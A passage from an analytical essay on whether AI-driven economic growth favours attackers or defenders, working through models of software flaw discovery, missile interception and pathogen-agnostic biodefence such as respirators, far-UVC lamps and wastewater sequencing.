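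Growth can still affect the threat from small groups in two ways. First, it may create many more attackers, because some attacks have a roughly fixed price. If an attack costs $1 million and everyone becomes a hundred times richer, a group that could once raise only $10,000 can now pay for it. Second, growth makes defences with a fixed price more affordable. Protection that costs $10 trillion would take a third of a $30 trillion economy, but only a third of one per cent of an economy a hundred times larger. This is the best reason to expect growth to help defenders, provided that attackers cannot overcome the protection by spending more.

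Faster growth makes one state's head start over another more valuable. If industry doubles every T months and one state is L months ahead, it has 2<sup>L/T</sup> times as much industry as its rival. A one-year lead therefore gives it twice as much if industry doubles yearly, and 4,096 times as much if it doubles monthly. The rival would normally catch up once both ran out of land, sunlight or room to shed heat. However, Shulman warned 80,000 Hours that the leader might by then have made its advantage permanent by claiming the oceans and the asteroids, which no state owns. The same lead would help an aggressor, so it favours whichever side is ahead rather than defence as such.

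This argument is hard to apply because k is rarely known. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn examined nine arguments for a defensive advantage in computing and nine for an offensive one, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer for the field. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on one narrow case, in which an attacker hides new flaws inside a proposed software fix and the attack costs about a thousandth as much as the defence. A rich country could afford a k of 1,000, but the volunteers who maintain a free program could not. The automated defences in that research also caught only about 62 per cent of the malicious fixes, so spending more would help only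 if it bought better defences.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

So far k has been constant, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often false. They describe a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments, and examine what happens when both investments grow by the same factor.

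In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender does not know which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. Only so many troops can fight usefully at one point, and the attacker must outnumber the defender there by some ratio to break through. For example, a front might have ten points, with room for one division at each, and the required ratio might be two to one.

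- With one division on each side, the attacker sends its whole division to one point, where it meets a tenth of a division. It loses two-tenths of a division and gets the other eight-tenths through.
- With three divisions each, it attacks at three points and gets 1.2 divisions through in total.
- With five divisions each, every point holds half a division, which is just enough to stop a full one, and nothing gets through.

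With equal forces on both sides, larger armies helped the attacker at first and then made invasion impossible, because the defender eventually had enough troops to close every gap. "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling and uses the Maginot Line as an illustration. France did not extend its fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round them. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

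Their model of software works in much the same way. A program contains N flaws, and each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort, A for the attacker and D for the defender. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker is left with the flaws that it alone has found. Up to the point where either side has found them all, the expected number of these zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N.

If there are ten flaws to find and both sides search equally hard, the attacker holds on average 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found) when each side has found one flaw, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 when each has found nine, and none when each has found all ten.

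Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of any one route defeats an attack along that route.
- Above some level of spending, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find a route where the defender has left a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails along every route, and achieves something if it succeeds along one.

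The second condition creates "defensive saturation", the point at which the defender has covered everything and the attacker gains nothing by spending more. A fixed-price defence needs this condition, which is the hardest of the four to meet.

### A worked example with twenty flaws

An attacker often needs only one good flaw, so the chance of holding at least one matters more than the expected number. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws and that each side independently finds each flaw with probability q. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker holds at least one such flaw is therefore

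1 − (1 − q(1 − q))<sup>20</sup>.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Expected number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 2% |

Better tools leave the defender less safe over most of this range. The defender does not regain the safety it had at q = 0.05, when both sides were searching badly, until q passes 0.95. After that the risk falls quickly. Attacks could therefore worsen for years in a society that is on the way to secure software, and early trends would not distinguish it from one that will never get there.

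The table overstates the chance of success for attacks that need several flaws at once. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, for example, used four zero-days. If an attacker needs two flaws, the chance of success at q = 0.99 falls from 18 per cent to under 2 per cent.

### What breaks the example

New code brings new flaws, but the example assumes a program that never changes. Suppose programmers introduce five flaws a month and each survives for two months before someone fixes it. The program then contains ten flaws at any time. If AI cuts the survival time to half a month, the number falls to 2.5. But if AI also leads programmers to write four times as much code with the same density of flaws, the number returns to ten. Attackers who also search four times as fast would exploit four times as many flaws a month as before, and the program would never reach saturation.

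The answer therefore depends heavily on how AI changes the rate at which flaws appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that AI multiplies the rates of new flaws, attacks and repairs by four. When only attackers use AI in that model, the number of exposed weaknesses rises substantially. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) instead keeps the rate of new flaws fixed, while AI increases the number of attackers and the speed at which defenders find and repair flaws. Both papers use illustrative figures. They help show which assumptions matter, but they do not predict which side will win.

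Defenders can escape this race by searching for flaws before they release the code, when attackers usually cannot examine it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, report that Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and had it fixed before release. They think it conceivable that well-funded companies will soon check all their software this way. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new flaw, so fixes need checking too.

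The two searches may also find the same flaws more often than chance would suggest. If both sides use similar AI tools, the defender will tend to find what the attacker finds, and Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that this overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case where both find exactly the same flaws, the attacker never knows of one that the defender has missed. The evidence from human researchers is less encouraging. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and a later RAND study supported him, though not conclusively. Overlap would also do little to hinder an attacker with a better tool than the defender's, because the attacker would still find flaws that the defender could not.

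Attackers and defenders rarely put in equal effort. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability a and the defender with probability d, q(1 − q) becomes a(1 − d). An attacker at 0.99 facing a defender at 0.9 has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed, compared with 18 per cent if the defender is also at 0.99. If the defender is at 0.99 and the attacker at only 0.05, the chance is about 1 per cent. It therefore matters who gets the best systems first, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the balance will depend partly on choices about access to models.

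Murphy and Stone doubt that the scaling result applies to most organisations, because it assumes that defenders respond to danger by spending more. Many companies have underinvested in security because they reasonably assumed that nobody would bother to attack them. If AI ends the shortage of skilled attackers, this will stop being true before the companies have changed their habits. Murphy and Stone expect many of them to invest only after suffering serious damage.

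Finally, a fix does nothing until someone installs it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If both sides find 99.9 per cent of the flaws, the chance that the attacker has a way into a machine rises from 2 per cent to 88 per cent when that machine is missing one fix in ten at random. Better searching barely reduces this figure, because the remaining danger comes from flaws the defender has already found but not fixed on that machine.

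### Which fields have a saturation point

Computing fits the conditions best. A finished program has a finite number of flaws, and if a defender finds and fixes them all, an attacker will find none in that program, however much they spend. But saturation is realistic only if defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them and the fixes reach the machines that matter. It also covers only flaws in software, so an attacker could still get in with a password that an employee gave away. Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks to future work.

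They left pathogens to future work as well, but their conditions suggest that whether a larger economy favours the defender depends on the type of defence. If defenders make a separate vaccine for each organism, every organism someone might build is another route of attack, and no budget could cover them all in advance. If they instead block the ways any organism reaches a person, such as the air in a building, there are far fewer routes to cover. A country could eventually filter the air in every building, and a richer attacker could not increase the number of buildings. Coverage need not be complete, because an epidemic dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Biological defence may therefore have a saturation point, provided that the barriers work against organisms designed to get past them.

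Missile defence probably has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a warship that protects itself with interceptors. If the attacker launches A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, each interceptor hits with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)<sup>D/A</sup>.

Suppose that P is 0.8 and Q is 1. With 100 missiles and 300 interceptors, the ship can expect 0.8 hits. With 1,000 missiles and 3,000 interceptors, it can expect eight, although the ratio is the same. Growth on both sides favours the attacker at every level, unless the defender can fill the sky so densely that no path remains open. According to the paper, this is doubtful because interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy one another. The paper describes saturation as more plausible for defensive drones,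 which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but still far from certain.

The same formula shows how much a defender gains by outspending the attacker. The ratio D/A is an exponent, so each extra interceptor per missile cuts the expected hits by four-fifths. Against 1,000 missiles, the ship would need about four and a half interceptors per missile, rather than three, to bring the expected hits back to 0.8. Shulman's thousands of interceptors per missile would reduce that number almost to zero if their failures were independent and they did not obstruct one another. These figures do not apply to a nuclear war, because a continent is much harder to surround with interceptors than a warship. But the nuclear claim depends on the same kind of numerical advantage, and a rival whose industry grew just as fast could remove it by building more missiles.

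## Blocking biological attacks with barriers, clean air and early detection

The biological claim starts from the fact that a virus or bacterium must reach a person's body to do harm, and cannot pass through a wall or a good filter. Shulman built a general argument on this in his 2020 essay *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*. In 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, presented a plan that applies similar ideas using mostly existing equipment.

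### Shulman's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Every pathogen needs a physical route into the body, so barriers and sterilisation work even on organisms that nobody has seen before.
2. Sequencing machines, which read the DNA or RNA in a sample, can detect unknown organisms as well as known ones.
3. Neither technology is much use to an attacker.
4. Defenders can install both before an attack, because they do not need to know what the attack will be.
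5. Both are becoming cheaper, and growing wealth makes them easier to afford.

Shulman concludes that a society with these defences could contain any new epidemic immediately, whether natural or deliberate. The defences are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they work without anyone having to identify the pathogen. He cares about this conclusion mainly because it affects long-run risk. At a constant risk of 0.05 per cent a year, a civilisation would suffer a biological catastrophe about once every 2,000 years. If the risk fell to nearly zero after a few dangerous decades, the civilisation might never suffer one.

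His model for a barrier is the maximum-containment laboratory (BSL-4). Staff wear pressurised suits and go through heavy sterilisation on the way in and out, while filters and low air pressure stop germs from escaping. A building could use similar equipment in reverse to keep germs out. These laboratories still have accidents, roughly one for every few hundred worker-years. If everyone in the United States lived behind barriers that failed once in 300 person-years, there would be more than a million failures a year. Barriers of this quality could not protect everyone, so the argument has to rely on making epidemics die out rather than preventing every infection.

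Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2025, Snyder-Beattie made a similar point with a thought experiment. If an attacker and a defender can both release substances into a box with one person inside, the attacker probably wins. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender can wall off the rest.

The main obstacle to Shulman's barriers is the cost of building them. He estimated that a BSL-4 laboratory costs $700 to $1,200 per square foot. At $1,000, giving each of 340 million Americans 100 square feet, about as much housing as people in India have, would cost $34 trillion, more than a year of American output. Greenhouses would add thousands of square feet per person, unless people sterilised food grown outside. Shulman expected mass production to cut the price severalfold, and he guessed that some rich countries could manage the conversion if they had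 years of warning and mobilised as they did in the Second World War. But he did not expect any government to spend so much on a speculative threat.

But if AI-enabled industry made the economy a hundred times larger, $34 trillion would be about 1 per cent of a year's output. Shulman suggests that people might then want sealed buildings just for the cleaner air. Robots could also do the jobs that now require people to go out and meet one another. His most ambitious version of the defence therefore depends on AI-enabled industry, while respirators and sequencing do not.

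The premise about offensive use is a matter of degree. Most research in biology helps attackers as well as defenders. In Shulman's example, a technology has a 60 per cent chance of doing some amount of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, so its expected benefit is only a fifth of the good it might do. He thinks cheaper sequencing adds little danger, because pathogens have small genomes that an illegal weapons programme could probably sequence anyway. Better protective equipment could add slightly more, because it would reduce the fear of accidents that discourages weapons research.

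Nothing technical stops a country from installing these defences early. But Shulman acknowledges that sequencing achieves nothing unless health authorities investigate what it finds. He expected many countries to have enough sequencing capacity by 2050, but he was extrapolating from past falls in price.

### Respirators

Snyder-Beattie's plan, *The four pillars*, combines respirators, protected buildings, early detection, and medicines developed after an attack. He does not think defenders can prepare a medicine for every threat in advance, since Soviet scientists bred plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. The other three measures would keep people alive and power stations running until the right medicine is ready. He thinks they could offer widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

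Air is the hardest route to close. People can sterilise water and surfaces, but they cannot stop breathing, and the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. Snyder-Beattie therefore gives priority to elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. Engineers rate a mask by its protection factor, the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means that 1 per cent of the particles get in. *The four pillars* gives these approximate figures:

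| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Elastomeric half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows in filtered air | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Hazard suit with its own air supply | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

Some elastomeric respirators also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If two people both wear one with a factor of 100, the dose that passes between them falls 10,000-fold. In a simple model, someone who inhales an average of d infectious doses has a 1 − exp(−d) chance of infection. With five doses, the chance is 99 per cent without a mask and 5 per cent with one. With 500 doses, the chance is still 99 per cent if only one person wears a mask, but 5 per cent if both do. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a 10,000-fold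 reduction would stop even measles. In the written plan, he claims only that it "might be sufficient" in the worst case.

There is much less evidence about how well respirators protect people while they work. *Powered Air Purifying Respirators (PAPRs) for Protection from Respirable Dust*, a paper about equipment for miners, reports that very few studies have measured this. In one from Japan, a powered respirator achieved protection factors between 16 and 993, with an average of 117, far below the 10,000 in the table. Another study measured more than 1,000 while people painted aircraft, so protection seems to depend heavily on the model and the job.

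Fit is another uncertainty. Snyder-Beattie said the model he brought to the interview would fit 90 per cent of faces at the first attempt, without training. But *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*, a paper on reusable respirators in healthcare, treats fit testing as necessary for elastomeric masks, as it is for disposable ones. It adds that workers need extra training in how to clean them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Conducting quantitative mask fit tests*, tested reusable masks on 225 people and found that full-face masks passed fit tests more often than the half-face masks Snyder-Beattie recommends. Beards break the seal, and healthcare workers dislike masks that make it hard to talk. Snyder-Beattie admitted he had not yet worn one for a full working week.

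Taking a mask off reduces protection even more than a poor fit does. If someone removes a mask with a protection factor of 100 for a tenth of their exposure, the overall factor drops to about nine. A better filter would hardly help, since even a perfect mask worn for the other nine-tenths would only give a factor of ten. Workers therefore need clean places to eat and sleep without masks.

### How many people need protection

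Epidemiologists write R<sub>0</sub> for the average number of people whom each case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Protection has to bring this average below one. Suppose that a share c of people use some protection, and that it cuts the chance of infection by a share e. If it guards only the wearer, spread falls to

R<sub>0</sub>(1 − ce).

If it also stops wearers from infecting others, it acts at both ends of a contact, and spread falls to

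R<sub>0</sub>(1 − ce)<sup>2</sup>.

For a very contagious disease with an R<sub>0</sub> of 10, one-way protection contains the epidemic only if ce is above 0.90, while two-way protection contains it if ce is above 0.68.

The squared formula makes an assumption that is easy to miss. It is correct if everyone leaves off the mask equally often, so that c is really the share of contacts in which each person wears one. If the same people never wear a mask, they go on infecting one another, and spread falls only to

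R<sub>0</sub>[1 − c + c(1 − e)<sup>2</sup>].

If 70 per cent of people wear perfect masks, the squared formula gives 10 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.9, which is low enough to end the epidemic. But if the other 30 per cent never wear one and mix freely, each infected person among them still infects three others in that group, and the epidemic keeps growing there.

The table shows how much use it takes to bring spread down to one when R<sub>0</sub> is 10.

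| Effectiveness (e) | One-way protection | Two-way, everyone lapses equally often | Two-way, the same people never use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 76% | 91% |
| 0.8 | Impossible | 85% | 94% |

Filtering the wearer's breath therefore helps most when nearly everyone cooperates at least some of the time. Snyder-Beattie expects people to cooperate when infection means almost certain death. He thinks COVID-19, though a disaster, wasn't deadly enough to motivate people in that way. His plan also reduces the number of people who have to cooperate, because most would stay at home while the 12 to 45 million American workers who keep essential services running went out in respirators.

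### The price of a stockpile

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a respirator for every American would be two orders of magnitude cheaper than missile defence, which costs the United States about $10 billion a year. The host, Rob Wiblin, gives the figure as "1% the cost" in the written summary of the episode. At $10 each, 340 million respirators would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over a 20-year shelf life. That is 1.7 per cent of the missile defence budget, so the claim slightly overstates the saving but is roughly right.

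The price and shelf life are both uncertain. Ten dollars is a target price, and Wiblin paid about $50 for each of his, although some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. Snyder-Beattie said that current tests suggest a life of 20 years but that more tests would be good, while *The four pillars* gives "more than 10 years". At $50 each and a life of ten years, the stockpile would cost $1.7 billion a year, ten times the earlier estimate. That is still a modest sum for a rich country, though none of these figures includes storage, delivery or spare filters.

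Protecting only key workers would be cheaper. Thirty million respirators would cost $300 million at the target price, which philanthropists could pay without government money. Wiblin guessed that the world has a billion key workers, whose respirators would cost $10 billion, or $500 million a year. In 2025, the only large order Snyder-Beattie knew of was from the US Department of Defense.

Even a cheap stockpile costs the defender far more than the attacker has to spend. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Snyder-Beattie compared this with the $100,000 it cost a researcher to make horsepox, a very similar virus, which gives a ratio of about 10,000 to one. The ratio for the full stockpile of respirators would be higher, at 34,000 to one. But unlike a vaccine, the same respirators would also work against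 other airborne viruses, so their cost would not rise with the attacker's spending.

### Cleaning the air

The simplest way to protect a building is to blow outside air in through a filter. The fan raises the pressure slightly, so air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. Doctors kept David Vetter, a boy with almost no immune system, alive for 12 years with a sterile room and a plastic enclosure, and laboratories use filtered rooms to breed mice without immune systems. Snyder-Beattie's team estimates that about 60 per cent of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibres that catches almost all fine particles. Householders might make the filters from fibreglass insulation. Snyder-Beattie said this worked only in theory and needed testing. He would consider the project a success if randomly chosen people could convert a building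 within two weeks and cut the pathogens inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

He thinks respirators and isolation would be enough for a time against a disease that spreads only between people. Sealed buildings become essential if the organism survives outdoors and blows in from soil or plants. Cleaner indoor air would still help in a hospital or an office, where people may share a room with someone infectious.

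Ultraviolet lamps clean the air without moving it. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has wavelengths of 200 to 235 nanometres and kills microbes. It also appears to be safe for skin and eyes within the official exposure limits, so the lamps can shine while people are in the room. Researchers measure the effect in equivalent air changes per hour, the amount of ventilation that would remove germs equally fast. If an infected person releases germs steadily into a well-mixed room with v real air changes an hour, and lamps add the equivalent of u more, the share of germs left in the air is

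v / (v + u).

Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions* describes a test in a room-sized chamber into which researchers continuously released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Far-UVC lamps cut the airborne bacteria by 92 per cent, equivalent to 35 air changes an hour, compared with five to 20 for other technologies. These figures imply that ventilation supplied about three air changes an hour, since 3/(3 + 35) is 8 per cent. Stronger light has achieved the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour, which would leave less than 2 per cent of the bacteria in the same room.

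Field results are much weaker. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, ran a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in four Australian care homes. For more than two years, they switched the devices on in some communal areas and off in others for six weeks at a time, then swapped them. They counted 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the devices on, but the statistical uncertainty ranged from 23 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher. Because the study had run longer than planned, they also analysed the trend over time and found 12.2 per cent fewer infections a week.

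In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger effect from Denmark, but it is hard to believe. They compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in the bedrooms too. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88 per cent lower in the home with lamps only in the common rooms, but 31 per cent lower in the home with more lamps, a reduction that chance could easily explain. Adding lamps should not make them less effective, and Kristensen and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of bias or chance. They had not assigned the homes at random, and the home with the best result also had its common rooms cleaned every day, unlike most of the others. The team's affiliations include the company that made the lamps.

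Part of the gap between the chamber and care home results comes from where people catch infections. The Australian devices were in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, but not in residents' rooms. If half of all infections happen in treated rooms, even perfect lamps can prevent at most half of infections. Lamps also do little about breath that passes directly between two people close together.

*Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, an analysis for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light of all kinds can suppress airborne spread by 30 to 75 per cent. For a disease with an R<sub>0</sub> of 10, each case would then infect between 2.5 and 7 others on average. Lamps alone would not contain it, but they would lower the ce that two-way masking must exceed from 0.68 to 0.62 with 30 per cent suppression, or to 0.37 with 75 per cent, provided that people lapse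 equally often. With the 9 per cent reduction from Australia, the requirement would hardly change.

Better trials are under way. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* is the protocol for a French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, planned to run until April 2026. Hidden filters block the light in some devices so that nobody knows which ones work. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a three-year trial that compares far-UVC lamps with identical dummies. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) argues that progress is slow because no company can afford to produce the standard of evidence that cautious institutions expect.

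Glycol vapour might be quicker to deploy. Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol appear to kill microbes by drying them out and disrupting their membranes, and theatres already use propylene glycol in fog machines. Experiments in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found reductions of up to 10,000-fold in airborne pathogens. Snyder-Beattie regards that as close to the best case, and expects a reduction of about 30-fold in a real building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. He believes the vapour is very safe to breathe, but wants more studies of long exposure. According to *The four pillars*, American production of triethylene glycol would cover the country's industrial floor space but only a fraction of its homes, although Wiblin's summary gives the impression that industry makes enough for every indoor space.

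### What early detection buys

People will not wear respirators against a disease they do not know about. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) distinguishes two ways a pandemic could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a lethal and very contagious disease frightens essential workers into staying home. A "Stealth" pandemic spreads widely before anyone notices. HIV spread for decades before scientists discovered it, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. An airborne virus with the same delay could infect most of the world before doctors saw anything unusual.

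Hospitals find new diseases by testing people who are ill, which can work well when symptoms appear quickly. Chinese scientists, for example, sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first known cluster. To find a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, laboratories have to test people who seem healthy. They can do this cheaply by collecting sewage or swabbing passers-by, then sequencing all the genetic material in the samples, which is called metagenomic sequencing. Software then removes the familiar sequences and looks for any that are new or becoming more common.

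Wastewater sequencing already operates on a large scale. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which serve 13 million people in nine states. Each sample produced about a billion pairs of sequence fragments. The results tracked the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza A and another common respiratory virus as measured by other tests. This is good evidence that sewage reflects what is circulating, but an engineered virus that resembles nothing in the databases would be harder to recognise. The usual preparation also filters out most bacteria, so the method cannot yet detect all types of pathogen reliably.

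Sensitivity is the main limit. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that one leading American group should be able, by the end of 2025, to detect a new virus before about 1 per cent of a population had caught it, which he called "not very good". Detecting a virus when a tenth as many people are infected takes about ten times as much sequencing, because a sample contains about a tenth as many fragments of the virus. *Advances in Wastewater-Based Epidemiology for Pandemic Surveillance* also lists the method's high cost and the difficulty of analysing so much data as limits.

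The time gained depends on how fast the disease spreads. If cases double every T days, finding an outbreak at a share p<sub>1</sub> of the population instead of a larger share p<sub>2</sub> gains

T × log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>2</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>) days.

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak at one infection per 100,000 people instead of one per 1,000 gives about 20 more days of warning but requires about 100 times as much sequencing. If the laboratory takes a week to report, that delay uses up about a third of the extra time.

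| Share infected at detection | Sequencing needed | Days until half are infected, doubling every 3 days | Days until half are infected, doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 17 | 169 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 27 | 269 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 37 | 369 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 47 | 468 |

Snyder-Beattie's target is to detect a disease by the time 0.1 per cent of people are infected, which he says would give about a month's warning before most people caught it. The table's figures roughly match this for a disease whose cases double every three days. Each tenfold increase in sequencing adds only ten days' warning for that disease, but 100 days for one whose cases double monthly. Sewage monitoring is therefore much better suited to slow, stealthy diseases, and Snyder-Beattie expects hospitals, rather than metagenomic sequencing, to provide the warning needed to contain a fast outbreak.

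Shulman hopes sequencing will become cheap enough for machines to sample the air in every building, for instance by sequencing what collects in the drip pan of an air conditioner, and for people to test themselves constantly. Health workers could then isolate carriers before they infected others. He cites early figures from the Italian town of Vò, where officials tested everyone in 2020 and found 3 per cent infected at first, 0.3 per cent ten days later, and then nobody. The town was also under lockdown, so the fall cannot be credited to testing alone. He argues that such testing would be worth a tenth of a country's output in any year when isolation was costing that much.

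Early warning also gives scientists time to develop a medicine. Snyder-Beattie's "wrench hypothesis" is a speculative reason to think that medicines will eventually favour the defender. Anything that copies itself must take in nutrients and run delicate molecular machinery, so some molecule should be able to jam it, as antibiotics jam bacteria. An attacker could also search for molecules that jam human cells, but these would be ordinary poisons, which do not spread from person to person. He does not expect anyone to be able to design such medicines on demand in the next few years.

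For now the best hope is a vaccine within 100 days, the goal of an international effort called the 100-day mission. That is too slow on its own, since the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80 per cent of China's population in six weeks. If cases double every three days, a warning when 0.1 per cent of the population is infected leaves 27 days before half is infected. Respirators and clean air would have to lengthen the doubling time to about 11 days to provide 100 days, and factories would then need more time to make the vaccine.

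## What could defeat or outpace biological defences

The physics behind Shulman's argument is hard to dispute, because a good filter stops small particles no matter who made them. The doubts are about the speed of an attack, the people the defences would not protect, targets other than the human body, and the number of attackers AI might create.

### A release in several airports

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that a deliberate pandemic could spread much faster than a natural one, because a terrorist could start it in several airports at once. He compares this with the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it. An airport release would spread faster, so even a vaccine programme that met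 its 100-day target would finish too late.

Recognising the disease far earlier than Snyder-Beattie's target of 0.1 per cent might still not be enough. Suppose doctors recognise it when only 1,000 people in the world have it. If cases double every three days, half of the world's 8 billion people will have caught it after about 22 more doublings, or 66 days. A 100-day vaccine would arrive before then only if the doubling time were longer than about 4.6 days. If doctors did not recognise the disease until there were 100,000 cases, the doubling time would have to be at least 6.5 days. The calculation treats the world as one well-mixed population, so it exaggerates the speed of an outbreak that begins in a single town but is more accurate for one that begins in many large cities.

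Esvelt gives two more reasons not to rely on medicine as the main defence. An attacker could release several viruses together, and each would need its own vaccine. A competent attacker could also choose or design a virus that resists published treatments, and there is still no vaccine even against HIV, a natural virus.

Esvelt still thinks equipment that prevents infection could make countries almost immune to such attacks, for a small fraction of their current defence spending. Because one respirator works against many viruses, his argument undermines plans that rely on vaccines but strengthens the case for protective equipment, provided that people have it before the attack or within days of it. When cases double every three days, each week of delay in handing it out multiplies the number of infections by about five.

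An attack on several airports might also be easier to notice, because monitoring stations in different cities would detect the same unfamiliar sequence at about the same time. Esvelt estimated that sequencing the wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network covering the world's main air hubs might cost tens of millions.

### People whom the defences would miss

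Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that if enough essential workers fell ill, or refused to go out without adequate protection, a country would lose some combination of food, water, power and law enforcement. In his 2022 paper, workers in those four services make up 4.6 per cent of the American population. Adding healthcare and critical manufacturing workers brings the total to just over 10 per cent, or about 35 million people, which is within Snyder-Beattie's range.

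Esvelt wants better equipment for these workers than the rubber half-face masks in Snyder-Beattie's plan. His hardest case is measles, where someone who shares a small room with a patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. A powered respirator in perfect condition would let in one to six of them. If each unit counts as one infectious dose in the simple model used earlier, the wearer would still have at least a 63 per cent chance of infection. Snyder-Beattie's claim that a 10,000-fold reduction would stop even measles therefore looks optimistic for the worst rooms. Frightened nurses might also refuse to work in masks that are good enough to end an epidemic. Esvelt would use germicidal lamps as well as respirators, though he warns that estimates of infectious doses are very imprecise.

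These workers also have to go home. If each of them lives with two people who stay indoors, about 30 per cent of the population shares a home with someone who goes out. Each of these households needs a filtered room, or the worker has to live elsewhere until the threat passes.

Even a minority who always refuse masks can keep a very contagious disease spreading, and people are more likely to refuse when the disease seems mild. Snyder-Beattie expects fear to make people cooperate. That is plausible in a "Wildfire" pandemic but not in a "Stealth" one, where most people feel well for years and have no visible reason to take precautions.

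Esvelt proposes relying on passive defences, such as ultraviolet lamps and better ventilation, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. He suggests that employers might pay for them. Common infectious diseases cost the United States an estimated $300 billion in 2017, about $2,000 per worker, so employers who could prevent many of them cheaply would have a reason to do so even if no attack ever came. The strength of that reason depends heavily on how well the devices work. Preventing half of these losses would save $1,000 per worker each year, but preventing only 9 per cent, like the reduction seen in the Australian care homes, would save $180.

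Protecting poor countries is partly a matter of money. Eight billion respirators at the target price of $10 would cost $80 billion, less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's yearly output. But people who have to earn or grow their food each day cannot isolate themselves for months, and Esvelt thinks daily testing of everyone would be impossible in much of the world. A rich country with good barriers might survive a pandemic that was a catastrophe for most of humanity, though travellers would keep bringing the disease back.

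### Crops, animals and organisms that persist outdoors

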